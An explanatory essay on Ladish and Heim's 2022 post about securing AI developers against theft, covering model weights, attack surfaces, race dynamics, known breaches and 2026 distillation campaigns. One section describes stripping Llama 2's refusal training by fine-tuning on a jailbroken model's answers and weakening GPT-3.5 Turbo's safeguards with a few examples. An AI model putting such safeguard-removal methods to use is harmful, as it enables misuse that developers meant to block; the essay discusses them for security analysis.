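# Ladish and Heim on information security for AI and the long-term future

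## The 2022 post and the terms needed to follow it

In May 2022, Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The essay argued that organisations building advanced AI need extraordinary protection against theft, above all by governments. Many effective altruists worry most about existential risks, which are events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The "long term future" in the title refers to the future that such an event would destroy.

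Ladish and Heim argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches or exceeds people at most tasks, could threaten human survival. They expected states and others to want it badly enough to break into the organisations developing it, their suppliers, and anyone else with strategically useful information. Better security, they argued, would keep powerful systems away from less careful actors and ease the competitive pressure on everyone else. They thought achieving it would take far more effort than anyone was then making.

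Ladish was on the security team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had been a security engineer at Concur Technologies, had led security for the cryptocurrency company Reserve, and had spent a couple of years working on risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Heim worked on AI hardware and policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He had studied computer engineering and done some security research, but noted that he had never worked in security full-time. Neither wrote on behalf of his employer. Ladish left Anthropic later in 2022 and went on to run Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI systems. Heim moved to the research organisation RAND and its graduate school, according to GovAI's page *Lennart Heim*.

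Ladish and Heim wrote the post to show how information security might affect the long-term future and to persuade effective altruists to prioritise it. They name only a few specific defences and say that awareness of the threat matters more to them than any single defence. They also recommend that people working to make AI behave as intended adopt the "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system could fail under deliberate attack. In their view, someone who worries that a code-writing model might be dangerous but considers the matter closed after running it inside an ordinary software container is not applying this mindset.

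### The 2019 post and a very small field

Ladish and Heim presented their essay as a follow-up to a June 2019 post, *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser 2019). "GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote from their experience as staff of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker. One long sentence in their post already contains the core of the later argument, which is that theft would raise the odds that a malicious or incautious actor deploys transformative AI first, and would worsen races that leave too little time for safety work. The 2019 post also covered biology, where a researcher who looks for weak points to fix them may end up informing an attacker. Ladish and Heim's additions were mostly about AI. They described what a defender has to protect, discussed who would attack it, and listed a set of recent break-ins.

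One reason Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote was that Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, and after sixteen months had found nobody. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures running large teams elsewhere, and the job was unusual and carried little prestige in the profession. Open Philanthropy was also wary of telling a stranger about its grantees' weak points, and of pushing grantees to work with someone they did not trust. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that the field of catastrophic-risk reduction could then use about 3 to 15 such experts, and that it would more likely than not need over 25 within ten years.

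Few people worked in this area, so the same names recur. Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked Ladish for comments on their draft. Three years later, Ladish and Heim thanked Muehlhauser for comments on theirs and drew on a list of serious security breaches he had compiled. They also thanked Ben Mann of Anthropic. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that he and Mann had been Anthropic's entire security team when the 2022 post came out, both part-time. Ladish, who no longer worked there, said the team had since grown to a few dozen and expected to double soon. If those jobs count as catastrophic-risk work, Anthropic alone had roughly met the 2019 forecast for the whole field in half the time.

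Ladish and Heim ended the 2022 post by promising another on careers, which would explain how to tell whether security work is a good idea for you, how to move towards it, and how other people working on AI risk could learn security skills. They seem never to have published it. When a reader asked in the comments whether they had written it, the only reply was a link to a career review on the website of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. The reading list on the EA Forum's *Information security* topic page includes the 2019 and 2022 posts but not a sequel.

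That career review, Jarrah Bloomfield's *Information security in high-impact areas*, comes closest to the missing post. Ladish contributed to it, and it was posted on the forum in January 2023. It covers the first two promised subjects at length, with advice to try free online exercises, take a defensive job at a place that already does security well, and treat certificates as optional. It barely covers the third. A few months later, 80,000 Hours promoted the field to its top tier of recommendations in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023).

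Readers of Bloomfield's review reasonably asked why an AI developer can't hire ordinary security professionals and explain its special worries to them. One respondent described talking to the head of security at a large technology company about the damage a leak from an AI startup could do to the world. The expert's suggestions included buying insurance to protect the startup from losing money. The respondent attributed this to habit, since most companies do not try to stop foreign intelligence services and do not count harm to outsiders. Later advice has still moved somewhat closer to the readers' view. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* now recommends the career path mainly to people who already have security experience, because they can learn about AI faster than a newcomer can learn security.

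### What information security protects

Ladish and Heim take their definition of information security from NIST, the US government's standards institute. NIST defines it as protecting information and the systems that hold it from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". The full entry also lists three aims that the post omits. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys the information. Availability means that the people entitled to the information can access it reliably and on time. Confidentiality, in the plainest definition under NIST's entry for that term, means that sensitive information "is not disclosed to unauthorized entities".

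Theft of a digital file breaks confidentiality but can leave integrity and availability intact. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original on the owner's machines, where it keeps giving customers correct answers, so the owner may learn of the theft late or never. Recovering the stolen copy would not undo the theft, because the thief can make more copies.

The aims also conflict. The easiest way to keep a file confidential is to put it on a computer with no network connection, but a company that sells access to a model has to keep that model online at all times. In its report on protecting frontier models, RAND (2024) treats this as a basic constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate its systems. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

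### Attack surface, and the example of GPT-3

Security engineers judge how hard a system is to defend partly by its *attack surface*. NIST defines this as all the places along a system's edge where an attacker could try to get in, take data out or otherwise interfere. Ladish and Heim illustrated the idea with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in a 2020 paper.

That paper had 31 authors. Each person on such a project has a laptop and needs some access to the model. Their code usually runs on rented cloud machines, which the AI developer's staff can set up wrongly and attackers can reach through the cloud provider. Other systems collect and clean the training data, or train and test the model. Customers send requests through an API, an interface that lets them use the model without holding a copy. All of this relies on software that the AI developer did not write. The kernel, or core,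 of the widely used Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code, and any of them could contain an exploitable mistake. Even a browser add-on or a laptop's antivirus program could be secretly sending files to an outsider.

In his 2024 talk, Ladish extended the list to include email, chat, shared documents, the company's code repository, and the free software libraries its code depends on, along with the people who maintain those libraries and the servers that host them. He said that individual products had become much harder to break into since 2000, but that any one system now contained many more of them.

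An attacker's chance of getting in grows with the number of entry points. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting into any given laptop in a year, and that the chances are independent. With *n* laptops, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 27 per cent for 31 laptops. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and getting into one laptop may not give the attacker access to the model if the company has isolated its systems from one another. Ladish thought such isolation was worth trying but "quite difficult" to achieve.

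People are also part of the attack surface, and Ladish and Heim wrote that they are generally its weakest part. An attacker can send a developer a forged message asking for a password, persuade a phone company to move the developer's number to another handset to receive login codes, or talk a help desk into resetting an account. Suspicion alone is not enough to stop these attacks. Bloomfield describes how John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, had doubts about a forged warning he received about his email account. When asked, the campaign's technical staff replied that the message was "legitimate". The aide who wrote the reply later said he had recognised the fake and meant to type "illegitimate". Russian intelligence obtained about 60,000 emails through the attack.

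### Model weights

To see what a thief would most like to carry off, it helps to know what a model consists of. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of fairly simple calculation. A typical step looks like this:

y = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the input, a list of numbers; W is a table of numbers that multiplies x; b is another list, which is added to the product; f is a fixed function; and y is the result passed to the next step. At the start of training, the values in W are more or less random. Training runs the model over a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts W and b to make its predictions slightly better. The model weights are the resulting numbers. Strictly, the values in b are called "biases", but RAND counts them as weights too. The architecture is the plan these numbers fit into, which sets how many layers there are, how large they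 are and how they connect.

Finding good values for the weights is expensive. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the computing work for GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years, where one GPU-year is a specialised processor running for a year, and repeated a rumour of more than 10 terabytes of training text. Someone who steals the finished weights by copying the file needs none of this money, computing or text, and does not have to repeat the research behind the training method.

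To use it, a thief still needs hardware and the model's architecture. A frontier model is too big for a household computer. RAND estimated that, again as of 2024, the computing cost of running one was under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about two-thirds of a cent per thousand words. (RAND's text gives nearly the same figure as the price of a single word, which must be a slip.) At two-thirds of a cent per thousand words, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for running it over nearly 12 trillion words. The architecture is a weak barrier, because a thief may be able to work it out from how the weights are arranged. For instance, the dimensions of each table W give the size of the layer it belongs to.

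### From stealing AI to stealing weights

Ladish and Heim wrote about protecting AI systems and intellectual property in general, and never singled out weights. Their examples include source code, chip designs and the private knowledge of policy researchers. One reader asked which secrets were worth keeping, given that most AI research was public and that others had already built open versions of GPT-3. Someone replied that habits were slowly changing, citing OpenAI's initial decision not to release the weights of GPT-2, an earlier model.

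RAND's report, whose acknowledgments include Heim for helping to edit and review it, focused only on weights for two reasons. First, weights give a thief the combined results of the computing power, data and research in a form that is ready to use. Second, a developer has a better chance of guarding weights than architectures or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had sole control of it. Weights fill terabytes, and although staff use them constantly, few tasks require anyone to read out the whole file. A company can therefore put them behind interfaces that let people run the model but make copying the weights hard.

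The argument that model weights are hard to steal because they are large depends on the speed of the connection. Sending out one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, which gives a defender time to notice, but only 13 minutes on a line a hundred times faster. Size therefore protects the weights only if the developer also limits or monitors outgoing data.

RAND acknowledges that the narrower question omits source code, architecture, training data and tampering with a model that isn't stolen, all of which matter to a developer's security. For Ladish and Heim's purposes, the largest omission is probably algorithmic insight, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A rival with enough hardware could use stolen insights to train a strong model of its own without the victim's weights. Guarding weights also makes no sense for an open-weight model,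 whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

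## Why theft would undermine safety and coordination

A developer that loses a model to thieves loses money. Ladish and Heim think everyone else loses too, because of who would then have the model and how other developers would react. They make the argument in a few sentences and skip some of its steps. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. *AGI could be catastrophic unless its builders are very cautious.* Ladish and Heim state this openly, as common ground among experts who disagree about how to build AGI safely.
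2. *Less cautious actors will try to steal it.* They state this openly too.
3. *A successful theft gives those actors something they could not soon have built.* This is a reconstruction. Ladish and Heim write that protecting AI systems would make it harder for incautious groups to get AGI, which is only true if those groups could not quickly get it some other way.
4. *Theft, or the fear of it, raises competitive pressure and rewards the uncooperative.* Ladish and Heim write that better security would reduce the pressure and hinder uncooperative actors. They do not explain how, so the mechanism is a reconstruction.
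5. *Better security can prevent enough theft to be worth its cost.* They give this as their own judgement, while calling the task extremely difficult.

The post covers coordination very briefly. It does not explain how a race between developers unfolds or discuss agreements to slow down.

The argument also assumes that caution affects the outcome. Theft would be an ordinary commercial crime if AGI were safe no matter who had it, and preventing theft would only delay disaster if AGI were always fatal. Ladish and Heim take a middle view, that AGI could cause extinction but could also make possible a stable future with little risk of extinction.

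### Would a thief be careless?

Ladish and Heim think the number of attempts to steal AGI depends on how much strategic value governments believe it has, even if they are wrong. A state that sees no strategic value in AGI has little reason to steal it, while one that overrates it will try.

In his 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish argued that actors willing to steal an AI model also tend to be careless with it, because of a selection effect. An actor prepared to break into a competitor and take its model is probably under pressure to catch up, and is unlikely to slow down once it has the model. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on the developer staying careful. Ladish's example was OpenAI's plan at the time to have human-level AI systems do the research needed to make AI safe. A thief could instead use the same systems for research on making AI more powerful.

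Some thieves have had other motives. Ted Hall was a 19-year-old physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, when he offered to spy for the Soviet Union. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the early atomic spies, he told his contact that the Soviets had to keep up so that nobody could blackmail them at a peace conference. An employee of an AI developer could leak a model for a similar reason, believing that this made the world safer. But the employee would have no say in what the recipient did with the model, just as Hall had no say in what Stalin did with the bomb.

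### What stolen weights are worth

In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, a 2024 podcast interview, Ladish told Daniel Filan that China stole plans for the F-35 fighter jet but could not put them into a 3D printer and get a plane. Building one takes a lot of know-how that nobody writes down. By contrast, a thief with suitable hardware can run stolen model weights straight away.

The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. The text a model learns from includes plenty about doing harm, so the developer trains it further to refuse harmful requests. Ladish guesses that this extra training is shallow and leaves the earlier knowledge in place. In 2023 his group tested how hard it was to reverse this training in Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They had a jailbroken model, one tricked into ignoring its safeguards, answer questions that Llama 2 would refuse, and then trained Llama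 2 on the answers. This cost a few hundred dollars at most. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the cost for the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, at under $200. Ladish said the retrained model would also discuss harmful topics that the training examples didn't mention.

Removing a model's safeguards has since become easier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes are enough. It also points out that an attacker doesn't always need the weights. Some companies let customers retrain closed models through an online service, and researchers used such a service to weaken the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A company can monitor that service and shut it down, but it can't do either with a stolen copy. A thief could also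 search the stolen weights for flaws that similar closed models may share, a risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises for open-weight models.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a more durable defence. They filtered dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model would have less hidden knowledge for retraining to revive. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), attempts to make safeguards hard to remove are promising but not yet robust, and a user can sometimes restore missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt. Filtering also works best against narrow dangers, such as knowledge of how to make a pathogen. A developer can't filter out a general ability to do research or write software, because that ability is what makes AGI valuable.

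Llama 2 was too weak to show how much harm a thief could do with an advanced model. When Filan raised the common criticism that such experiments ignore what people can already find with a search engine, Ladish agreed that this was the right comparison. The experiment also concerned refusals, and getting a model to refuse questions about anthrax is much easier than getting an AGI to reliably do what its developer intends.

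For AGI, Ladish argued that safety measures tend to make a system less useful, so a thief who is behind in a race will be tempted to remove them. He called this "a very specific story" and doubted that anyone would make an AGI safe through this sort of retraining. The experiment therefore supports the fairly modest claim that a developer's safety precautions do not automatically carry over to whoever takes its model.

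### Ideas and other ways to catch up

One LessWrong reader of the 2022 post agreed that state hackers are extremely hard to stop but doubted that this mattered much, because very little AI research spreads through espionage. That argument was reasonable while most research was public, but it applies less well to model weights, which aren't published in papers.

Secret ideas may be worth more than model weights. Ladish told Filan that source code was probably more important to protect than weights to prevent catastrophic misuse. A careful developer might deliberately delay making its model more powerful, but someone who stole the training methods could do it anyway.

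The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in detail. A stolen insight doesn't give the thief a working model, as stolen weights do, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If someone had stolen the technique before its inventors published it, every language model the thief went on to train could have been more useful.

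Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of insights could match the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. The rival would still need enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to use the insights, though a thief without these could sell the insights to someone who had them. Weights are therefore more useful to a poorly equipped thief, while a well-equipped one may gain more from insights.

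Insights are also harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways an attacker could obtain such insights, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. The experts thought human methods, such as getting an employee to talk, were highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The historical evidence on how much time theft saves is mixed. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, copied an American design. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questioned whether spying saved the Soviets any time, because they checked the stolen material so laboriously, but he accepted that it saved them a lot of uncertainty. Someone who stole an AI model would have less checking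 to do, because they could quickly find out whether it works by running it.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will matter less if developers can build very powerful AI just by making existing kinds of model larger, because there will be fewer clever ideas to steal. This argument seems to apply only to ideas, since stolen weights would still give the thief the results of expensive training.

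Evidence from other industries suggests that thieves often fail to profit much. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) collected 164 publicly known cases of espionage against US firms, 80 per cent of which benefited China. Successful espionage cut the victims' revenue and research spending by about 40 per cent within five years. Failed attempts had no such effect, which suggests that the thefts caused the losses. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60 per cent over a decade, but China's exports showed no net gain. Most of these thieves still had to turn a secret into a product. Stolen model weights require much less of that work, so the figures may understate what an AI thief would gain.

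A rival can also catch up without breaking in. One way is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that distillation gets around measures that protect weights because it doesn't require access to them, and that Chinese companies were already doing it at scale. Wildeford wrote in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that it is unclear how much ability distillation transfers. Another way is to start from an open-weight model. The best of these trail the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

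Both routes reduce what a thief gains from a model that is already on sale. Neither helps much with a model that the developer is still testing, because outsiders can't send it questions. A thief therefore gains the most during testing, which is also when a careful developer most needs time.

### How theft changes a race

An invented example shows how theft could discourage caution. Suppose a leading developer is nine months ahead of a rival and pauses for six months to test a new model. If the rival works equally fast, it closes six months of the gap, and the leader finishes the pause three months ahead. But suppose the rival steals the model when the pause begins and has it running a month later. It has then drawn level, and after five more months of work it is five months ahead. If the probability of theft is *p*, the leader's expected lead in months is

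3(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 3 − 8*p*

This reaches zero at *p* = 37.5 per cent. A leader that thinks theft is more likely than that can expect to end the pause behind, and may skip the tests even if nobody is trying to steal the model. An agreement to pause together would face a similar problem, because either side could gain by stealing the other's work and continuing in secret.

The pause sets the leader back six months whether or not a theft occurs. If it had kept working, it would have been nine months ahead without a theft and one month ahead after one. Theft makes it hard for the developer to pause because it takes away the lead the developer was going to use for testing.

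Now suppose the rival works at a third of the leader's speed, perhaps because it has far fewer chips. Measured in months of the leader's work, it closes only two months of the gap during the pause, so the leader stays seven months ahead. If it steals the model, it draws level after a month and then gets only about 1.67 months ahead. The expected lead is

7(1 − *p*) − 1.67*p* ≈ 7 − 8.67*p*

This reaches zero at about 81 per cent. The leader can tolerate more than twice the risk of theft, because a rival short of computing power can use the stolen model but can't improve on it quickly. Restricting a rival's access to chips can therefore partly make up for weak security.

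Stolen ideas can undo some of that benefit. In the 1940s, the Western Allies tried to keep other countries from building atomic bombs by buying up the world's high-quality uranium ore. Spies gave the Soviets a design that used plutonium, which the Soviets could make from their lower-quality ore. Stolen insights that reduce the need for computing power could weaken chip restrictions in the same way.

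The example counts only the lead, so it leaves out any attack the thief might carry out with the model. It also assumes that a rival works at the same speed before and after the theft, although a powerful enough model could speed up the rival's own research. On the other hand, Ladish thought that OpenAI would survive the theft of GPT-4, because the thief would still need the company's code and engineering skill to train the next model.

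Averages can also mislead when being slightly ahead is worth far more than being slightly behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied such a race and found the danger greatest when competitors are hostile, close together and aware of each other's progress. Espionage tends to create all three conditions.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found an exception in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), which models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. A state far behind a hated rival may cut corners because it sees no other way to win, and it may take fewer risks if the race is closer. Theft could then make the laggard more careful. But hostility also increases the danger in this model, and theft can easily create hostility. The discovery of the spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have made an agreement on international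 control of nuclear weapons less likely.

Theft might also slow a race by making research less profitable. Another LessWrong reader wondered in 2022 whether the risk of theft was already discouraging companies from spending more on large models. Kao and Tadepalli found that victims spent less on research, which fits that idea, but the revenue losses were concentrated in industries that do relatively little research. AI developers do a lot of research and may well react differently.

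Spying can also make a race less intense. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that developers have less reason to cut corners if they know their competitors are far behind, and that spying could help check whether others are keeping an agreement. The commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm. A reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* went further, arguing that without spying a leader wouldn't know it was leading. It would have to assume that its rivals were at least level and would spend as little as possible on safety.

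This objection is serious against total secrecy but weaker against securing model weights. A developer can protect its model and still publish test results or let inspectors in. But governments may not believe what it tells them. The Soviets trusted the stolen plutonium design partly because two spies had supplied it, which made it less likely to be an American trick. Good security would deprive rivals of some information that they find reassuring because they stole it.

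Ted Hall argued decades later that ending the American nuclear monopoly had led to a somewhat safer balance of power. The Korean War is evidence against him. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but backed one in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. Even if spying saved the Soviets only a year or two, it may have affected whether and when that war happened.

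### Is security worth the cost?

In the invented example, cutting the probability of theft from 50 to 20 per cent adds 2.4 months to the leader's expected lead over an equally fast rival. By this rough measure, the security is worth having if it delays the leader's work by less than that. A developer may still spend too little on security, because it pays the full cost while everyone benefits from a safer race. Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons", in which developers that pay for strong security fall behind those that don't.

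Strong security can also hinder safety work. The post *implications of the ai security gap* argues that measures strong enough to stop a state would slow safety research a lot. Protecting ideas is likely to be more disruptive than protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for insights. All but the lowest centre on compartmentalisation, or limiting how much any one person knows. The first two levels are ordinary good practice, while the top two could involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

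Secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to notice that an AI system is unsafe, and secrecy rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. Background checks can drive talented people to less careful competitors. During the Cold War, the United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

This spending is easier to justify if it can stop the most capable states, but several readers of the 2022 post doubted that it could. One person replied in the EA Forum comments that the question was open and worth testing, because many strategies for making AGI safe will fail if nobody can secure its development.

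## Who would steal AI systems, and what has happened since 2022

How much security a developer needs depends on who wants to steal its models. Ladish and Heim divide attackers into two groups. The first is ordinary cybercriminals, such as gangs that lock a company's files and demand a ransom. Ladish and Heim write that keeping these criminals out of a modern AI project is difficult, but not extraordinarily difficult. The second is state actors (a government's hackers or spies, or a group working for them) and advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, well-funded attackers who stay hidden in a target's systems for a long time. Most APTs are also state actors. Ladish and Heim think this second group is extremely hard to stop.

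Part of the difference is that state hackers can afford to use a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't repaired. Ladish told Filan in 2024 that one for the Chrome browser might cost a million dollars. Using it is also risky, because the victim may notice and the maker may then fix the flaw. Ladish thinks the best state hackers can get into almost any single target but must choose which targets are worth the expense.

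Ladish and Heim expected AI developers to be targets of theft, partly for military reasons. They wrote that China had used automated propaganda against Taiwan's 2018 elections and might want a model like GPT-3 for the same purpose. Models that write code, such as OpenAI's Codex, might help make hacking tools. Thieves would also have a commercial motive, since AI companies had raised $216.6 billion in investment, including at least a couple of billion for companies specifically pursuing AGI. Stealing from these companies is especially attractive if the theft is hard to detect or punish.

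The motive for theft that most worried Ladish and Heim was a belief that AGI itself is strategically important. Military and intelligence staff can read the same arguments that persuaded effective altruists, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and may fear that a rival will build AGI first, as states feared with nuclear weapons. A government that thinks AGI is far off may see less reason to steal AI systems, but Ladish and Heim argued that developers would produce more useful applications as they got closer to AGI, and that states would want some of those anyway.

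### Suppliers and policy researchers

The post also names as targets companies that don't build AGI but supply chips, computing power or software. These suppliers can give a spy a way into their customers' systems. They also have secrets of their own, which are especially valuable to a country that can't buy their products because of export bans. In his 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish said that the hackers who stole the F-35 plans started with some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others.

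AI governance researchers, who study how governments and companies should manage AI, may know about systems still in development. Ladish and Heim expected states to be most interested in national organisations and those relevant to the military.

Information can be worth stealing even if it contains no technology. Ladish gave the example of Chinese state hackers who stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. The records included security clearance forms, which list applicants' debts, relationships and foreign contacts, the sort of information a blackmailer would want. The CIA kept its records elsewhere, but according to Ladish, China could identify CIA officers posing as diplomats because they were missing from the database, where real diplomats would have been listed.

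### What the known break-ins show

Ladish and Heim chose their examples to cover a wide range of difficulty. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, was at the expensive end, and they put its cost to a government in the millions of dollars. One version took over an iPhone without the owner touching anything. The attackers sent the phone a PDF document disguised as a picture. A flaw in the code that read the document let them build a tiny virtual computer out of simple operations on pixels and use it to take control of the phone. They could then delete the message.

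The 2020 takeover of Twitter accounts belonging to Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others took relatively few resources. The attackers tricked a few employees into giving them access to Twitter's internal tools. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ used similar deception to get into NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. It took source code, information about graphics cards, and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. Ladish and Heim thought teenagers were probably behind the Twitter attack, and saw early hints that teenagers were behind the NVIDIA attack too. Lapsus$ also stole source code from Microsoft and broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses.

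The post cites Muehlhauser's list of breaches as evidence of state hacking, since neither of the cheap attacks shows state involvement. In one breach on the list, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 US drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs.

It is hard to turn such cases into a forecast, because nobody writes a news story about a break-in that failed, and many successful ones never come to light. Let *N* be the number of attempts, *s* the share that succeed and *d* the share of successes that become public. The number of known cases is then

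*K* = *N* × *s* × *d*

The number of known cases doesn't show how often defenders stop an attempt. Ten known cases could come from 1,000 attempts, of which 2 per cent succeeded and half of those successes became public, or from 250 attempts, of which 80 per cent succeeded and one in twenty of those successes became public.

There is some evidence that *d* is low for states. Ladish compared leaked records of the US National Security Agency's targets with what was public at the time, and found that the public had not heard about most of them. He told Filan that he had felt the lack of feedback in security work at Anthropic. An engineer running a website can measure how often it is down, but a security team that sees no intruders may have kept them out, failed to notice them, or not yet attracted any. Ransomware is easier to study because the criminals announce themselves.

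The attacks that took few resources support a narrower conclusion that doesn't depend on these unknown rates. If a group of teenagers could get into NVIDIA in 2022, a competent intelligence agency could have too. This is only weak evidence of how NVIDIA would fare today, or how a developer that has spent heavily on security since then would fare.

### Leaks and an insider at Google

The best-known leaks of model weights since 2022 involved no break-in. In early 2023 Meta let researchers request the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a couple of weeks someone had posted them online. Ladish called the leak predictable because Meta had given thousands of people access, and suspected that Meta had expected it. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer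 had leaked it. Both developers had already shared the weights, so these cases are poor evidence of how well a developer can protect weights it hasn't shared.

An insider is someone with legitimate access who steals, leaks or is pressed into helping a thief. On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information about AI, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the documents concerned AI chip technology, which he wanted for a startup in China.

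The case fits the 2022 post in two ways. Ding took hardware secrets of the kind that Ladish and Heim thought would attract thieves, and the jury that convicted him of espionage found that the theft was for the benefit of the Chinese government. But Ding was an employee who wanted to start a company, not a state hacker with a zero-day. Better protection against outside hackers wouldn't have stopped him, because Google had hired him in 2019 and given him access.

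### The distillation campaigns

The largest body of evidence since 2022 concerns distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. Lawfare also reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

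Anthropic blamed three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In April the White House accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of running industrial-scale campaigns. China's embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. By July the US government was accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. The government also defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

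On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning. In its announcement, reprinted by Intelligence Community News, the NSA accused Chinese companies of spreading their requests across many AI providers and cloud platforms so that no single company would notice the pattern. The NSA argued that this lets them keep closing the gap with American developers without paying for the same research, computing power and electricity. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and, according to MeriTalk, accused them of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

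These figures come from the affected companies and the US government, and both have reasons to exaggerate the threat. Still, three competing developers had reported the practice months before the agencies published their warning. The disagreement is partly about what to call the practice. Lyngaas's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* describes an allegation of stolen trade secrets, but the accused companies got their material by querying a product open to customers, often under false names.

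The campaigns are clearer evidence for the commercial motive the post described than for the kind of attacker it described. Ladish and Heim expected states to hack into developers, but the accused here are companies. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies went no further than saying the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing.

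There is also some support for the military motive. The NSA argues that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* covers Chinese research on that subject. The American response also bears on the post's point about belief, because at least one powerful government now treats frontier models as a matter of national security, which makes it more plausible that its rivals do.

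### Has a state stolen the weights of a frontier model?

In a February 2024 talk, Ladish said he expected that state hackers had already stolen model weights or other crucial intellectual property from AI companies, though there seems to be no publicly confirmed case. He cited no particular incident. He based his guess on how capable such hackers are, how weak he thought the companies' defences were, and how seldom anyone detects this kind of attack. He added that the models of the time were not dangerous enough for such a theft to be a catastrophe.

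The lack of a confirmed case since then is only weak evidence that he was wrong. Suppose someone starts out thinking a theft is as likely as not, and that the public would hear about one in five such thefts. After hearing nothing, they should lower their estimate from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent

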